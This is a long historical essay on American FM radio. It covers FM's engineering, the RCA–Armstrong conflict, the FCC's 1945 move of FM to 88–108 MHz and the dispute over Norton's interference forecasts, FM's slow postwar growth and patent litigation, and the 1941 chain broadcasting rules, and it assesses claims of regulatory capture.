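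Some noise still gets through, because a stray wave also makes the station's frequency waver. Suppose the stray wave is a tenth as strong as the station and 15 kilohertz (kHz) away from it. An AM receiver that reproduced such high notes would turn it into a tone a tenth as strong as the loudest programme sound. In an FM receiver, it shifts the frequency up and down by a tenth of 15 kHz, or 1.5 kHz. If the station's frequency swings by 75 kHz on the loudest sounds, the stray tone is only a fiftieth as strong as those sounds. If the swing were only 15 kHz, FM would do no better than AM. Stray waves closer in frequency to the station cause less disturbance, and those further away cause tones too high to hear.

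The wide swing uses a lot of spectrum. Carson's rule, a formula from the AT&T engineer John Carson, estimates the width of an FM signal as twice the sum of the largest swing and the highest audio frequency. For a station that transmits sound up to 15 kHz, that gives

2 × (75 + 15) = 180 kHz

An FM channel is 200 kHz wide, compared with 10 kHz for AM. The whole AM band of the 1940s, from 550 to 1,600 kHz, would have held only five FM channels, so FM needed a different band.

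Early experimenters hoped that a tiny frequency swing would let them fit an FM station into a narrower channel, which would let in less static. This fails because, by Carson's rule, an FM signal with almost no swing is still 30 kHz wide, the same as an AM signal carrying the same sound. In 1922 Carson wrote that FM "inherently distorts without any compensating advantages whatever". Armstrong found in 1932 that he could greatly reduce static by making the band wider.

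FM also suffers less interference from other stations. According to *Rainbow in the Sky* (Slotten 1996), a study of the early regulation of FM, an AM listener would notice an unwanted station that was a twentieth as strong as the wanted one, while on FM it had to be half as strong. Many FM stations can therefore share a channel, provided that their signals don't travel far. A distant signal more than half as strong as the local one can break into the programme or replace it, and the official case for the 1945 move rested on how often that would happen.

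### Armstrong and RCA

Armstrong, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, had already invented circuits that most radios used. In 1922 he sold RCA the rights to one of them, became its largest individual shareholder and promised it first refusal of anything new. He received his patents on wide-band FM in 1933, and RCA supported his tests from late that year. In the spring of 1935 it asked him to remove his equipment from the NBC station in the Empire State Building, because it wanted to concentrate on television there. Armstrong accepted that RCA was entitled to do this. He objected to the campaign against FM, the improper lobbying and the misleading engineering evidence that he believed followed.

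RCA knew FM well by then. James O'Neal, reviewing Gary Frost's book *Early FM Radio* in Radio World, reports that 44 of the 83 American FM patents filed between 1920 and 1934 were RCA's. RCA had tested FM on the air as early as 1925, and one of its engineers, Clarence Hansell, had patented early versions of the circuit that trims the wave. Armstrong had access to much of this research while keeping his own work secret. Frost's findings undermine the picture of Armstrong as a lone inventor whom a hostile industry ignored. They also mean RCA can't have overlooked FM through ignorance when it spoke to regulators in 1936.

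In an annual report published in January of that year, the FCC said that stations above 30 MHz would probably serve a radius of only 2 to 10 miles. Armstrong's tests had reached more than 80 miles. A few weeks later the FCC's chief engineer, Charles Jolliffe, took a job at RCA, where his main task was to get good frequencies for television. At the FCC's 1936 hearing on the higher frequencies, Jolliffe spoke for RCA about "high frequency broadcasting" without mentioning FM or the tests that RCA had sponsored. He later said that the phrase included FM. That year the FCC gave FM room for four channels and experimental television room for eight.

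In late 1939 RCA asked the FCC to make television's experimental channels permanent. That would have left FM no room to expand beyond its four channels, when more than a hundred stations had already applied. The FCC's new chairman, James Lawrence Fly, disliked RCA's power over broadcasting and thought FM could reduce it. Armstrong showed the FCC confidential RCA engineering reports on FM that the company had withheld in 1936. In 1940 the FCC turned RCA down, took a channel from television and gave FM forty channels between 42 and 50 MHz, with commercial broadcasting to begin in January 1941. Until then, RCA's lobbying for television had held FM back for about four years.

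### The industry planning board

The government halted the civilian radio industry's growth during the war, and Fly wanted a plan for the frequencies above 30 MHz ready before the war ended. In November 1942 he suggested that the industry set up a body to advise the FCC on engineering. The Radio Technical Planning Board, backed by at least 18 trade and professional associations, started work in September 1943 and soon had 600 members on thirteen panels. Its founders told the panels to consider only engineering. Cyril Jansky, an FM pioneer who chaired the FM panel, thought this was unrealistic because the number of channels each service should have was mainly a question of public policy.

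In April 1944 William Lodge, director of engineering at CBS, told Jansky's panel that distant signals might ruin reception on FM's existing band. An NBC engineer reported that receivers in the United States had picked up European television stations on the same frequencies. The panel asked the opinion of J. Howard Dellinger of the National Bureau of Standards, who had been the radio commission's chief engineer in 1928. Dellinger replied that the fear was "not well founded", but added that no frequencies were free of such problems. The panel voted 17 to 3 to keep FM where it was, in a wider band. Lodge voted with the majority but repeated his warning in an article that August.

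When the FCC opened its own hearings in September 1944, FM's supporters did little to fight a move they believed most engineers opposed. Lodge and T. A. M. Craven, a former commissioner now representing the station owner Cowles Broadcasting, proposed moving FM to around 100 MHz. In October the FCC heard from Kenneth Norton, one of its own engineers, whom it had transferred to the War Department for the war. His testimony became the main technical argument for the move.

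### Norton's forecast

Norton worried about the ionosphere, the part of the upper atmosphere where sunlight has split some molecules into ions and free electrons. These electrons can bend a radio wave back to the ground hundreds or thousands of miles away. At a given angle, a layer needs four times as many free electrons per cubic metre to return a wave of twice the frequency, so higher-frequency waves are more likely to pass through into space.

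Two kinds of reflection mattered for FM. The first came from the F2 layer, the highest, which gains electrons when the sun has many spots, about every eleven years. Norton forecast that at the next sunspot peak this layer would reflect signals at frequencies FM was using. The second, called sporadic E, came from dense patches that form irregularly at a lower height, mostly in summer, regardless of the sunspot cycle.

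The FCC's report of June 1945, which the broadcasters' trade association NAB (1945) reprinted for its members, estimated both kinds of interference. At 53 MHz, F2 reflection would cause up to 470 hours of interference over a sunspot cycle like the last one, concentrated in three years, and might cause 2,650 hours if the next cycle matched the worst on record. Above 84 MHz it would cause none. According to the text in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1945), listeners at the edge of a station's range could expect 140 to 480 hours of sporadic E interference a year in the lower band, compared with 6.5 to 25.5 hours at 84 MHz. The sporadic E estimates assumed a fully occupied channel and a poor receiver, which needed the wanted signal to be ten times as strong as the interfering one.

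On these figures, sporadic E was a bigger problem than the sunspot problem Norton raised, which got most of the attention. Spread over eleven years, 470 hours is about 43 hours a year, or half of one per cent of the time, while the FCC estimated 1.6% to 5.5% for sporadic E. Amateurs' experience also supported the sporadic E estimate. They had made thousands of contacts by sporadic E on their band at 56 to 60 MHz, and a representative of their league said there was no record of one at 112 to 116 MHz.

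Armstrong and five other specialists disputed the F2 forecast. Norton had argued that measurements from Washington could not settle the question, because signals from South America would reflect from the F2 layer above the equator, where wartime observations in Hawaii suggested the layer was denser. Armstrong pointed out that one reflection could carry a signal about 2,200 miles at most, and the equator was some 3,000 miles from the big eastern cities. A South American signal would therefore need at least two reflections, the last within about 1,000 miles of Washington. Measurements from Washington gave no sign that the layer reflected anything above 40 MHz there.

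Slotten writes that Norton admitted this mistake well before the FCC decided but still expected trouble at 50 MHz when the sunspots peaked. Broadcasting, however, reports that at the June hearing Norton denied having made any "basic error". Armstrong said that Norton had admitted the error at a secret meeting in March. He also said that someone had since replaced a sentence in the confidential report of that meeting, completely changing its meaning.

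Armstrong calculated that at 60 MHz even listeners at the edge of a station's range would have perfect reception 99.86% of the time. He also said that the FCC had applied unusually bad measurements from Atlanta to the whole country. RCA's Harold Beverage testified that he had found little interference between Chicago and New York, which were just the wrong distance apart for sporadic E. Under questioning, however, he accepted that FM at 48 MHz would suffer some interference if the sunspots were as numerous as Norton expected. Armstrong also claimed that the higher band would have more interference from bending in the lower atmosphere, but the FCC cited Beverage's statement that this effect changed only slowly with frequency.

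### The decision of 27 June

In January 1945 the FCC proposed to put FM at 84 to 102 MHz. After more hearings it narrowed the choice in May to three bands, beginning at 50, 68 and 84 MHz, and planned further measurements. In June the War Production Board announced that factories could return to civilian radio as soon as Japan surrendered. The associations of set makers, television broadcasters and FM broadcasters all demanded an immediate decision and asked for the lowest of the three bands. Eugene McDonald, the president of the set maker Zenith, wrote to a friend on 12 June that the FCC seemed about to choose that band. The FCC heard two days of argument, dropped its plan for more measurements and on 27 June voted unanimously for 88 to 106 MHz. It extended the band to 108 MHz in August.

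The set makers had also weakened their own case. A good FM receiver could ignore an unwanted signal up to half the strength of the wanted one, so such receivers would have had much less interference in the lower band. Most manufacturers at the hearing would not say that their post-war sets would be that good. The FCC quoted this against them, and Broadcasting understood that it had helped decide the matter.

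The FCC said it had a duty to serve the whole country, including farms that depended on weak signals, and would not accept an inferior service "during the decades to come" in order to start sooner. It expected competition to reduce the extra cost of equipment for the higher band. Opponents had once predicted a delay of two years or more, but the FCC noted that by June the estimate was four months. An RCA engineer had given the same figure for receivers.

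The order left the following equipment out of date:

| | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FM receivers | about 400,000, most of which also received AM | FCC, June 1945 |
| FM receivers | 500,000 | figure the FM industry generally used |
| Commercial FM stations | 67 authorised by December 1941 | Slotten |

Both receiver figures are uncertain. In November 1941 the FCC counted 150,000 sets in use, and makers were adding 1,500 a day. At that rate the total would have taken another five and a half months to reach 400,000, and by then the country was at war. The number of stations is also a maximum, because some authorised stations were not on the air. The FCC let existing stations use 42 to 44 MHz temporarily, and it had seen a converter that would sell for about $10. At that price, converting 400,000 sets would have cost their owners about $4 million, not counting new transmitters for the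 stations.

In return, FM got 90 channels instead of 40, more than the 75 the planning board had asked for. The FCC reserved 20 of the 90 for non-commercial educational stations. That 22% share was close to the quarter of broadcasting facilities that the Senate had refused to set aside for non-profit groups in 1934, and this time no AM station had to give up a frequency.

### What later measurements showed

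The sunspot forecast could be tested almost at once. In *Sunspots and Very High Frequency Radio Transmission*, published in October 1947, Norton (1947) reported that the sun was more active than at any time since the discovery of radio. In November 1946 listeners in England had heard an American amateur on the 50 MHz band, which the ionosphere would not have reflected in an ordinary year. Norton expected the ionosphere to carry signals across the United States at up to 48 MHz on a typical day in November 1947, and at up to about 55 MHz on the best days.

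These figures show that 88 MHz was a safe choice. Even on the best days Norton expected, the layer would have needed about two and a half times as many electrons to return a signal that high. The figures are much weaker evidence that the band from 50 to 68 MHz was unusable. In this exceptional year, cross-country reflection at 55 MHz would have reached only about the lowest quarter of that band. Norton also calculated from ten past sunspot cycles that 50 MHz would carry signals across the country for half the time in fewer than 0.14% of months, or about one month in sixty years. This calculation measures something different from the 470 hours in the FCC's report, so it cannot directly refute that figure, and signals sometimes traveled more easily to other countries. But it suggests that sunspots would have caused only occasional interference in winter.

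After the war, long-distance reception was common enough for the public to notice. According to TIME's *Reflected Waves*, television viewers picked up pictures from cities that should have been far out of range. The article's opening does not establish how often this happened or on which channels, so it supports the FCC's concern but does not confirm its figures for hours of interference.

The FCC had put television into the frequencies that it said were too poor for FM, including most of the old FM band. Armstrong's supporters found this especially suspicious, and they had reason to if a rule is judged by whether its details match its purpose. The FCC replied that it chose FM's place first because FM had only one band, while every other service in this part of the spectrum also had space elsewhere. It regarded television's low channels as temporary, until television could move above 480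 MHz.

The official reason was also incomplete. In September 1944, before Norton testified, the FCC's engineering staff recommended moving FM to 86 to 116 MHz, with 150 channels. Fly, the commissioner who had done most for FM, favoured higher frequencies for both FM and television because each would have room to grow. Slotten concludes that the interference evidence helped justify a plan that officials had first devised to help FM. The FCC preferred to defend the plan on technical grounds because Fly's economic policies had brought years of attacks from Congress and the industry. Fly left in November 1944, and his successor, Paul Porter, was less willing to defend such policies.

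### Who wanted the move

In March 1945 TIME listed the main parties on each side. RCA and NBC opposed the move. The likely interests shown in the table come mostly from Slotten.

| Party | Position | What it had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| RCA and NBC | against | AM network; television equipment for the lower frequencies |
| General Electric, Zenith, Stromberg-Carlson | against | made most of the pre-war FM equipment |
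| FM Broadcasters Inc. | against | existing FM stations |
| CBS | for | AM network; wanted television above 300 MHz |
| Cowles Broadcasting | for | shared CBS's plan for television |
| Blue Network (later ABC) | for | AM network |
| Philco and Crosley | for | large radio makers with little invested in FM |

RCA did not change its mind. Winifred Mallon's report in the *New York Times* the day after the decision, reprinted on the website *FM Broadcasting History*, lists RCA and NBC among those whose "strongly expressed opposition" the FCC had overruled. Beverage, one of RCA's best experts, signed the statement accusing Norton of a basic error, which would have worked against RCA if it secretly wanted the move.

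RCA had an interest in television that favored the lower band, so its support for that band does not mean it had come to favor FM. It had designed its television system for frequencies that FM would now take over, and the television broadcasters' association supported the lower band because it left television better placed. The FCC rejected the lower band, but its final order partly met the objection and gave RCA much of what it wanted for television. The order moved some other radio services so that television could immediately use all thirteen of its channels below 300 MHz. NBC's president said the network had recommended the lower band but commended the FCC for a quick decision, and its chief engineer was "delighted" that television and FM could both go ahead.

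CBS had a better-documented interest in moving FM. It was working on a high-definition colour television system that needed wide channels at much higher frequencies. Putting FM in the middle of the existing television band would disrupt RCA's system and strengthen the case for moving television elsewhere. When Porter, who had worked for CBS, raised the charge that the networks wanted to stifle FM, Lodge called it "absolutely not true". In Slotten's view, Lodge was mainly fighting RCA over television. CBS got only part of what it wanted. The FCC left television where it was but promised to move it to higher frequencies sooner.

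The set makers divided mostly according to what they had already spent on FM. General Electric, Zenith and Stromberg-Carlson would lose designs, tools and a head start, while Philco and Crosley would start level with them. Arthur Freed, who spoke for the pioneer FM manufacturers, said the decision favoured makers of AM sets. Zenith's McDonald wrote that nobody should be happy about it "except possibly the radio chains". The change resembles raising rivals' costs, except that the pioneers mostly lost money they had already spent, while later entrants avoided the loss. Hallicrafters was an early maker but supported the change. It had made sets that covered both bands since 1940, so it lost less than the others.

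### The historians and the evidence for capture

Armstrong reacted mildly at first. In Broadcasting's next issue he said FM could go ahead on the new band and give better service than AM, and that he had done his original work at 110 and 117 MHz. In 1937 he had told a government committee that he expected much less trouble at 100 MHz than at 40. In February 1948 Television Digest (1948) reported that a House committee was deeply impressed by his account of how the FCC had treated FM, though it had not yet heard the other side. By 1950 he was calling the move one of the major mistakes in engineering history, and he believed the AM networks had enlisted powerful politicians to bring it about.

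Armstrong's supporters wrote the standard history. Lessing's biography, *Man of High Fidelity* (1956), appeared two years after Armstrong killed himself and drew on private papers that his widow made available. Lessing called the book "partisan as regards the man". Frost found that Lessing's account of the first public demonstration of FM wrongly included crumpling paper and other sound effects that nobody who attended reported hearing. According to Slotten, Lawrence Longley's 1968 article on the 1945 move closely followed Lessing and used no archives. Erickson went further in *Armstrong's Fight for FM Broadcasting* (1973), describing a "loosely planned campaign" by interests in industry and government, and told readers who wanted an unbiased account to "forget it".

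Later retellings dropped even Erickson's hedging. A blog post, *Summer Reading* (2017), says that the FCC moved FM "at the behest of RCA", which told the agency that interference made the change necessary. But RCA testified against the move.

Slotten searched the FCC's records and Armstrong's papers and found no evidence that RCA's executives privately favoured the move, although FM's supporters suspected it at the time. This is not conclusive, because Jolliffe's papers and the relevant RCA records have apparently not survived. Still, RCA's public testimony and the number of channels television lost both count against the suspicion. By Slotten's count, FM's allocation in this part of the spectrum grew from fewer than 35 channels to 90 between the late 1930s and 1946, while television's fell from 19 to 13.

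The popular charge against RCA fails Carpenter and Moss's strict test on both intent and action, because nobody has shown that RCA wanted the 1945 move, and it is known to have argued against it. CBS comes closer to meeting the test because it wanted FM moved and worked for it, but its known aim was to change television. It is also hard to say that policy moved away from the public interest when FM gained so much room, even if the FCC underestimated the delay and exaggerated the danger from sunspots. Wagner's theory that officials yield to whoever dominates the technical record does not fit either, because most of the industry's experts opposed the move and the FCC followed its own engineers.

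The charge is stronger for 1936. RCA did want television to have the spectrum, and it hired the FCC's chief engineer to get it. It also kept relevant test results from the FCC, and FM ended up with four channels. But no letter or draft shows that withholding the results caused the FCC's choice. At most this was weak capture, and it lasted only until the FCC reversed the result in 1940.

The later order could still entrench AM even if nobody had plotted to do so. Armstrong, a partisan in the dispute, estimated that it set FM back by more than two years, compared with four months in the FCC's report. Freed told the FCC that manufacturers had already ordered parts for 15 million AM receivers by June 1945, and any family that bought one of those sets had less reason to buy another soon. Each month without FM sets in the shops helped the owners of AM stations, including NBC, which had asked the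 FCC to choose the other band.

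## FM radio after the change, 1945–1954

FM grew quickly on its new band at first. Television Digest reported that by October 1945 the FCC had 532 applications for FM stations, most of them from AM operators. In January 1947 the FCC's chairman, Charles Denny, predicted that the number of stations on the air would rise from 136 to more than 700 by the end of the year, but it reached only 278. The total passed 700 in 1949, when some owners were already handing back their licences. Slotten quotes a January 1950 speech in which a commissioner complained that "FM channels in the sky go begging".

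The figures below come mostly from FCC reports that Erickson collected, and those from 1946 on appear to be for the end of June.

| Year | FM stations on the air | FM stations authorised | FM receivers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 46 | – | 400,000–500,000, for the old band |
| 1946 | 55 | 456 | – |
| 1947 | 238 | 918 | – |
| 1948 | 587 | 1,020 | about 2 million |
| 1949 | 737 | 865 | 3.5 million |
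| 1950 | 691 | 732 | 5.5 million |
| 1951 | 626 | 699 | – |
| 1952 | 629 | 648 | – |
| 1953 | 594 | 601 | – |
| 1954 | 528 | 569 | – |
| 1955 | 493 | 552 | – |
| 1956 | 472 | 546 | – |
| 1957 | 530 | 561 | – |

### Too few sets

When factories returned to civilian work, most made AM radios. FM sets made up only 1.4% of output, or 181,000 radios, in one early year, probably 1946. Erickson gives the year as 1947, but a commissioner said in September 1947 that makers had already produced about 600,000 FM sets that year. They expected to make 15 million AM sets. Denny told broadcasters in October 1946 that some manufacturers could not get materials and others had put off making FM sets because they saw "a lush market for cheap AM receivers".

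The FCC made the change harder for buyers. Several manufacturers were preparing radios that covered both the old and new FM bands, which would have been useful from the first day. In August 1945 the FCC's chairman, Paul Porter, warned them that the commission might shut down the old band at once if they sold such sets. He said the extra band would raise the price for no good reason. In 1946 a family could therefore buy either a cheap AM set that received all the popular programmes or a more expensive FM set that received very few stations. Many FM sets also could not reproduce the high notes that made FM sound better.

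According to Lessing, General Electric had expected the industry to sell well over five million FM sets in the first years after the war. The public owned 5.5 million by June 1950, about two years late. In the year to that June, the number of receivers rose by two million while the number of stations fell by 46. The shortage of sets explains FM's slow start better than its decline.

### The single market plan

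The 1940 rules set no limit on an FM station's power, so the only limit was what manufacturers could build, about 50 kilowatts (Broadcasting, 1940). Stations on high ground had enough range to pick up and rebroadcast one another's programmes. The Yankee Network in New England and a group of stations around New York did this, which saved them the cost of renting telephone lines.

In 1945 Paul Kesten, the executive vice-president of CBS, proposed that each FM station should cover only one city and the area around it. The official argument was that this would make room for more stations, since stations with a shorter reach can use the same channel closer together. The FCC adopted the plan. Armstrong's station at Alpine, New Jersey, eventually had to cut its power from 50 kilowatts to 1.2, and the Yankee Network's main FM station had to cut its power to a third.

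| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the Alpine station | 50 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Reach of a strong station | more than 80 miles in tests | 40–50 miles |
| Area | up to about 20,000 square miles | 4,800–7,200 square miles in New York |

The first area is simply a circle with a radius of 80 miles. Using it overstates the loss, because a signal that engineers could receive in tests was not always good enough for daily listening. The New York figures come from Television Digest's October 1945 report and match the 40 to 50 miles that Lessing gives. The new band did not cause the smaller areas. In a notice that the NAB printed in 1945, the FCC told applicants that in most cases a station's range would not differ materially between the bands.

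CBS stood to gain from the plan. Its strongest AM affiliates could still reach several states at night, and no FM station could compete over that distance. FM stations that wanted to form their own network now had to rent lines from AT&T at twice the ordinary rate. The Continental FM Network still linked as many as 41 stations. Salop and Scheffman's idea of raising rivals' costs fits this case better than it fits the change of band, because the line rental was a continuing expense for the networks' new competitors.

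But the plan also had drawbacks for the networks. In October 1945 NBC and CBS protested that the FCC had given their New York stations smaller coverage areas than stations outside the networks. NBC's station would cover 4,800 square miles, while its best-placed competitor would cover 7,200. CBS said its station would cover 62% of the area of its best-placed competitor. The limit did little harm to ordinary local broadcasters. Wayne Coy, who chaired the FCC in 1950, said that a typical city FM station could cover 300 to 500 times the area that many small AM stations covered at night.

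The evidence for capture is stronger here than for the 1945 change of band, because a network wrote the plan and the FCC adopted it. It is still unclear whether the plan hurt the public, since it traded a few large stations for many smaller ones.

In 1946 Zenith, General Electric and Armstrong asked the FCC to let FM use the old band as well. The FCC refused, partly because listeners might get used to one band and ignore the other. It also rejected a later request to keep a few high-powered stations there to relay programmes. In October 1947 Denny left the FCC to become vice-president and general counsel of NBC. Senator Charles Tobey, who investigated the FCC's treatment of FM, suggested that NBC's hiring of Denny was connected with decisions that had favoured RCA. RCA's Charles Jolliffe, who had also come from the FCC, testified that he first proposed the job to Denny late in a conference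 that summer or autumn. The hearings did not prove that there had been a deal, and Denny's public criticism of the set makers in 1946 does not suggest that he was working against FM.

### AM owners and their FM stations

Broadcasting (1940) predicted that many AM owners would fear competition from FM and that most would promptly apply for FM licences. In January 1947 people with AM interests held 74% of the licences for FM stations on the air, and people with newspaper interests held 36%, including some who also had AM interests. People with neither held 12.6%. Less than a year earlier the FCC had said it agreed "wholeheartedly" with a Senate committee that wanted wide diversity of ownership in FM.

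An AM owner might want an FM licence to keep it from a competitor, or as insurance in case FM replaced AM. Neither motive gave the owner much reason to draw listeners away from a profitable AM station. The FCC allowed owners to broadcast the same programmes on both, and most did so all day, so listeners got less static but no new programmes. The networks also gave free FM time to advertisers who bought AM time. Lessing compares this to selling goods below cost to drive out competitors, because independent FM stations had only advertising time to sell. Three years after the change of band, independents took in $1.1 million and spent $4.2 million, according to Amador's *Edwin Armstrong* (1990).

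The permission to repeat programmes also kept many stations on the air. About 80% of FM stations in 1949 shared staff and premises with an AM station, which the FCC thought kept their costs down. The popular programmes were on AM, and without the right to repeat them, owners would have had to pay for new ones while few people had FM sets. Independent stations mostly played classical records, which were cheap and attracted a small audience. Some earned extra income by supplying background music to shops and offices, but the FCC banned this from April 1951 to July 1955 on the grounds that broadcasters should serve the general public. The ban hurt independents most because they had no AM revenue.

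Edward Bowles, a communications engineer who had studied television regulation for a Senate committee, testified in 1958 that the FCC should have slowed the growth of AM if it wanted FM to succeed. Erickson supports him by noting that the FCC authorised 1,263 AM stations but only 245 FM stations from 1949 to 1956, and takes the gap as a sign of official preference. But applicants asked for only 43 new FM stations in the year to June 1949 and 16 in the following year, so most of the gap probably reflects what people wanted to build. Bowles's point still has some force, because anyone who could get a new AM licence had less reason to take a risk on FM.

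Television competed with FM for the same money. The number of television stations rose from 12 in 1947 to 494 in 1957, and from 1950 demand for television sets took up factory capacity that might have gone to FM. In 1949 Sarkes Tarzian, a station owner in Bloomington, Indiana, bought a newspaper advertisement to explain why he was investing in television rather than FM. He said that fewer than 3% of local residents had FM sets and blamed television for most of the FM station closures. Tarzian was not a neutral witness, because he had recently promoted a rival to FM without success.

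Television can explain why broadcasters had less money for radio, but not why they put so much of what was left into AM. By Amador's figures, the number of AM stations rose from 1,062 to 3,008 over the same ten years.

### The patent suit

Armstrong charged manufacturers a royalty on each FM set they sold. General Electric, Westinghouse, Zenith and Stromberg-Carlson paid, and by 1949 he had collected nearly $2 million. RCA would not pay a per-set royalty. In 1940 its president, David Sarnoff, had offered Armstrong a flat $1 million for a licence. Armstrong refused because he thought a flat fee would be unfair to the companies that were paying royalties.

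RCA was used to collecting royalties on radio patents from other manufacturers. When it began to sell FM sets in 1946, it used its own circuit, the ratio detector, which trimmed the wave and recovered the sound in one stage instead of two. RCA maintained that this was a different invention from Armstrong's and licensed it to Philco, Admiral, Motorola and others. Armstrong argued in a 1948 technical paper that it combined two of his steps without any new principle. RCA's own early FM patents gave it some grounds for contesting his claims.

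In July 1948 Armstrong sued RCA and NBC in federal court in Delaware, accusing them of infringing five of his patents and inducing others to do the same. His main patents had two years left. From February 1949 the lawyers questioned witnesses before the trial, a procedure meant to shorten it. RCA's lawyers questioned Armstrong for a year, asking how he filled in bank deposit slips and why his trademark was oval, until the court stopped them. His own lawyers then won the right to see every RCA document on FM and spent most of the next two years on them.

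Armstrong's side believed RCA was deliberately stalling. Once the patents expired, a court could only award damages, not order RCA to stop making FM sets, so RCA had a good reason to delay, though the huge search of its files also took time. Five years after the questioning began, there had still been no trial. When the estate's suit against another manufacturer, Emerson, came to court in 1958 on the same charges, the trial took less than five weeks.

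At the end of 1953 RCA proposed a one-year option to pay $1 million for itself and another $1 million for its licensees. Armstrong turned this down and sued the remaining manufacturers before the time limit for suing ran out. He killed himself on 31 January 1954. Later that year RCA settled with his estate for $1,040,000, about the same amount he had refused in 1940. His widow continued the other suits. Motorola, the last company to hold out, lost in a lower court and settled in 1968 after the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. The estate received about $10 million in all.

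RCA and its licensees made FM sets without paying Armstrong, so the dispute did not keep sets off the market. It affected FM mainly by using up money he had been spending to promote it. Keeping the Alpine station on the air had cost him close to $1 million, and the Continental network closed after his death. Armstrong's licence terms may also have slowed FM. Lessing, his sympathetic biographer, thought some of the companies that refused licences might have accepted a lower royalty, which Armstrong would not offer.

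### The recovery

The number of authorised FM stations rose in 1957 for the first time in nine years. By then the biggest cities had almost no free AM channels, and many new AM stations could broadcast only during the day, so investors could enter a large city only through FM. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *FM Radio*, an encyclopedia entry, also attributes the rise to income from background music and to the growing number of people who bought high-quality sound equipment.

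Stereo gave listeners a clearer reason to buy an FM set. In April 1961 the FCC approved a system that combined parts of designs from General Electric and Zenith, and stations began using it in June. A quarter of commercial FM stations had stereo by 1965.

Between 1964 and 1966 the FCC also limited how much an FM station could repeat from an AM station with the same owner. The rule first applied in markets of more than 100,000 people, and by 1967 most of these FM stations had to broadcast separate programmes at least half the time. FM's share of radio listening was a quarter in 1972 and a third in 1974. FM's audience first passed AM's in 1979.

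FM did all this on the band that the FCC had chosen in 1945, so the change of band cannot explain much of the delay after the first few years. The coverage limit also remained. In 1962 the FCC still held stations in the crowded North-East to a radius of about 40 miles, although it allowed 65 miles in most of the country. The limit had crippled the early relay networks, but ordinary stations still found an audience later.

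There is a stronger case that the rule on separate programmes mattered, because FM's audience grew sharply after it, but the rule does not explain all of that growth. The number of stations had already been rising for seven years, and WDVR in Philadelphia was competing with the city's leading AM stations within four months of opening in 1963. Stereo was also spreading during the same years. If the FCC had imposed the rule in 1946, it might have done harm, because most FM stations then depended on an AM owner's money.

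The change of band and the shortage of sets probably delayed FM by about two years. For most of the following decade, FM probably struggled because AM owners had little reason to develop their FM stations, investors could still get AM licences, and television took much of the available money. The coverage limit mattered mainly to independent networks, and the patent dispute had a smaller effect.

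### Would a market in frequencies have helped?

Hazlett blames the FCC for much more of the delay. According to the Hoover Institution's review of *The Political Spectrum*, he holds that FCC planning slowed FM, cable television and mobile phones by decades because no regulator could know the best use of each frequency. He would sell frequencies to the highest bidder. Amador would skip the auction and let broadcasters acquire unused frequencies by broadcasting on them, as the judge in the Oak Leaves case allowed in 1926.

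FM stations would have had more protection in 1945 if they had owned their frequencies. They could have refused to move or demanded compensation for their transmitters. They could also have sold background music without asking permission, and paid neighbouring stations to accept more interference so that they could raise their own power. Hazlett's argument is strong in these cases because the FCC imposed each restriction.

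Private ownership of frequencies would have done less about the longest-lasting causes of FM's difficulties. It would not have made manufacturers build FM sets sooner, persuaded advertisers to pay for a small audience, or required owners to broadcast separate programmes on FM. RCA, which wanted FM's old frequencies for television, could have tried to buy them. AM owners would probably have bought many of the rest, since they had the money and had filed most of the applications in 1945.

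## Network rules and television, 1941–1953

In 1941, as the first commercial FM stations opened, the FCC adopted rules to weaken the networks' control of AM radio. The rules opened the affiliates of NBC and CBS to competitors and led RCA, NBC's parent company, to sell one of its two networks. The FCC ruled against RCA again in 1950, this time over colour television, but reversed that decision in 1953. Its 1952 plan for television channels went against the advice of RCA and CBS but still protected both from new competitors.

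### The rules on chain broadcasting

By 1938 NBC and CBS owned or were affiliated with 28 of the country's 30 clear-channel stations, the AM stations with the widest reach at night. The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) described the contracts that tied affiliates to the networks. These usually ran for five years and barred a station from carrying any other network's programmes. The networks also held options that let them claim a station's hours even if it had already scheduled something else. Besides CBS and NBC's two networks, the Red and the Blue, the only national network was Mutual, which a group of stations controlled.

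Exclusive contracts mattered because cities had few stations. Of the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, fewer than 50 had three or more full-time stations. If the Red, the Blue and CBS each had an exclusive contract with one station in a three-station city, Mutual had no station left to sign. It could not reach 45 cities of more than 50,000 people and had only limited access to over 20 more. In October 1939 Mutual had the exclusive right to broadcast baseball's World Series. When it offered the games to stations tied to NBC and CBS, the two networks reminded the stations of their exclusive contracts. The FCC concluded that thousands of potential listeners missed the series.

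NBC had no written exclusivity clause until 1936. It added one after some of its affiliates began carrying Mutual's programmes, and the FCC inferred that NBC wanted to hinder the new network. Mutual likewise put restrictions into its more important contracts when a fourth national network, Transcontinental, was planned. It also proposed that the FCC ban exclusive contracts only in cities with three or fewer comparable full-time stations. The FCC refused because this would have let Mutual into those cities while protecting it from newer networks.

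The FCC thought NBC's less profitable Blue network protected the Red by occupying stations that a competitor could have used. In 1938 NBC paid the 17 independent stations on the basic Red network $2.8 million for carrying sponsored programmes, and the 18 on the basic Blue network $0.8 million. In Milwaukee, Toledo, Salt Lake City and Jacksonville, both NBC networks had an outlet and Mutual had none.

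Networks needed no licence of their own, so the FCC regulated them through the stations. Most of the eight rules in its order of 2 May 1941 denied a licence to any station whose network contract contained a forbidden term.

| Practice | Rule of May 1941 |
|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts | A station could carry any network's programmes |
| Territorial protection | A station could not keep its network's rejected programmes from a neighbouring station |
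| Length of contracts | One year at most |
| Options on time | A network could not claim hours a station had already scheduled |
| Refusing programmes | A station could reject programmes it reasonably thought unsuitable |
| Network-owned stations | No second station in the same area, and none where good stations were too scarce |
| Two networks under one owner | No licence for their affiliates if the networks overlapped |
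| Advertising rates | A network could not control what a station charged for its other time |

The incumbents fought the order in public. In its pamphlet *What the New Radio Rules Mean* (1941), CBS compared the rules to a sugar-coated "bitter pill". NBC's president, Trammell, predicted drastic changes in American broadcasting in *Statement* (1941), his testimony to a Senate committee. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1941) titled its editorial "Five vs. the Public", after the five of the seven commissioners who had voted for the rules. In the report it issued with the order, the FCC had predicted that the rules would strengthen network broadcasting.

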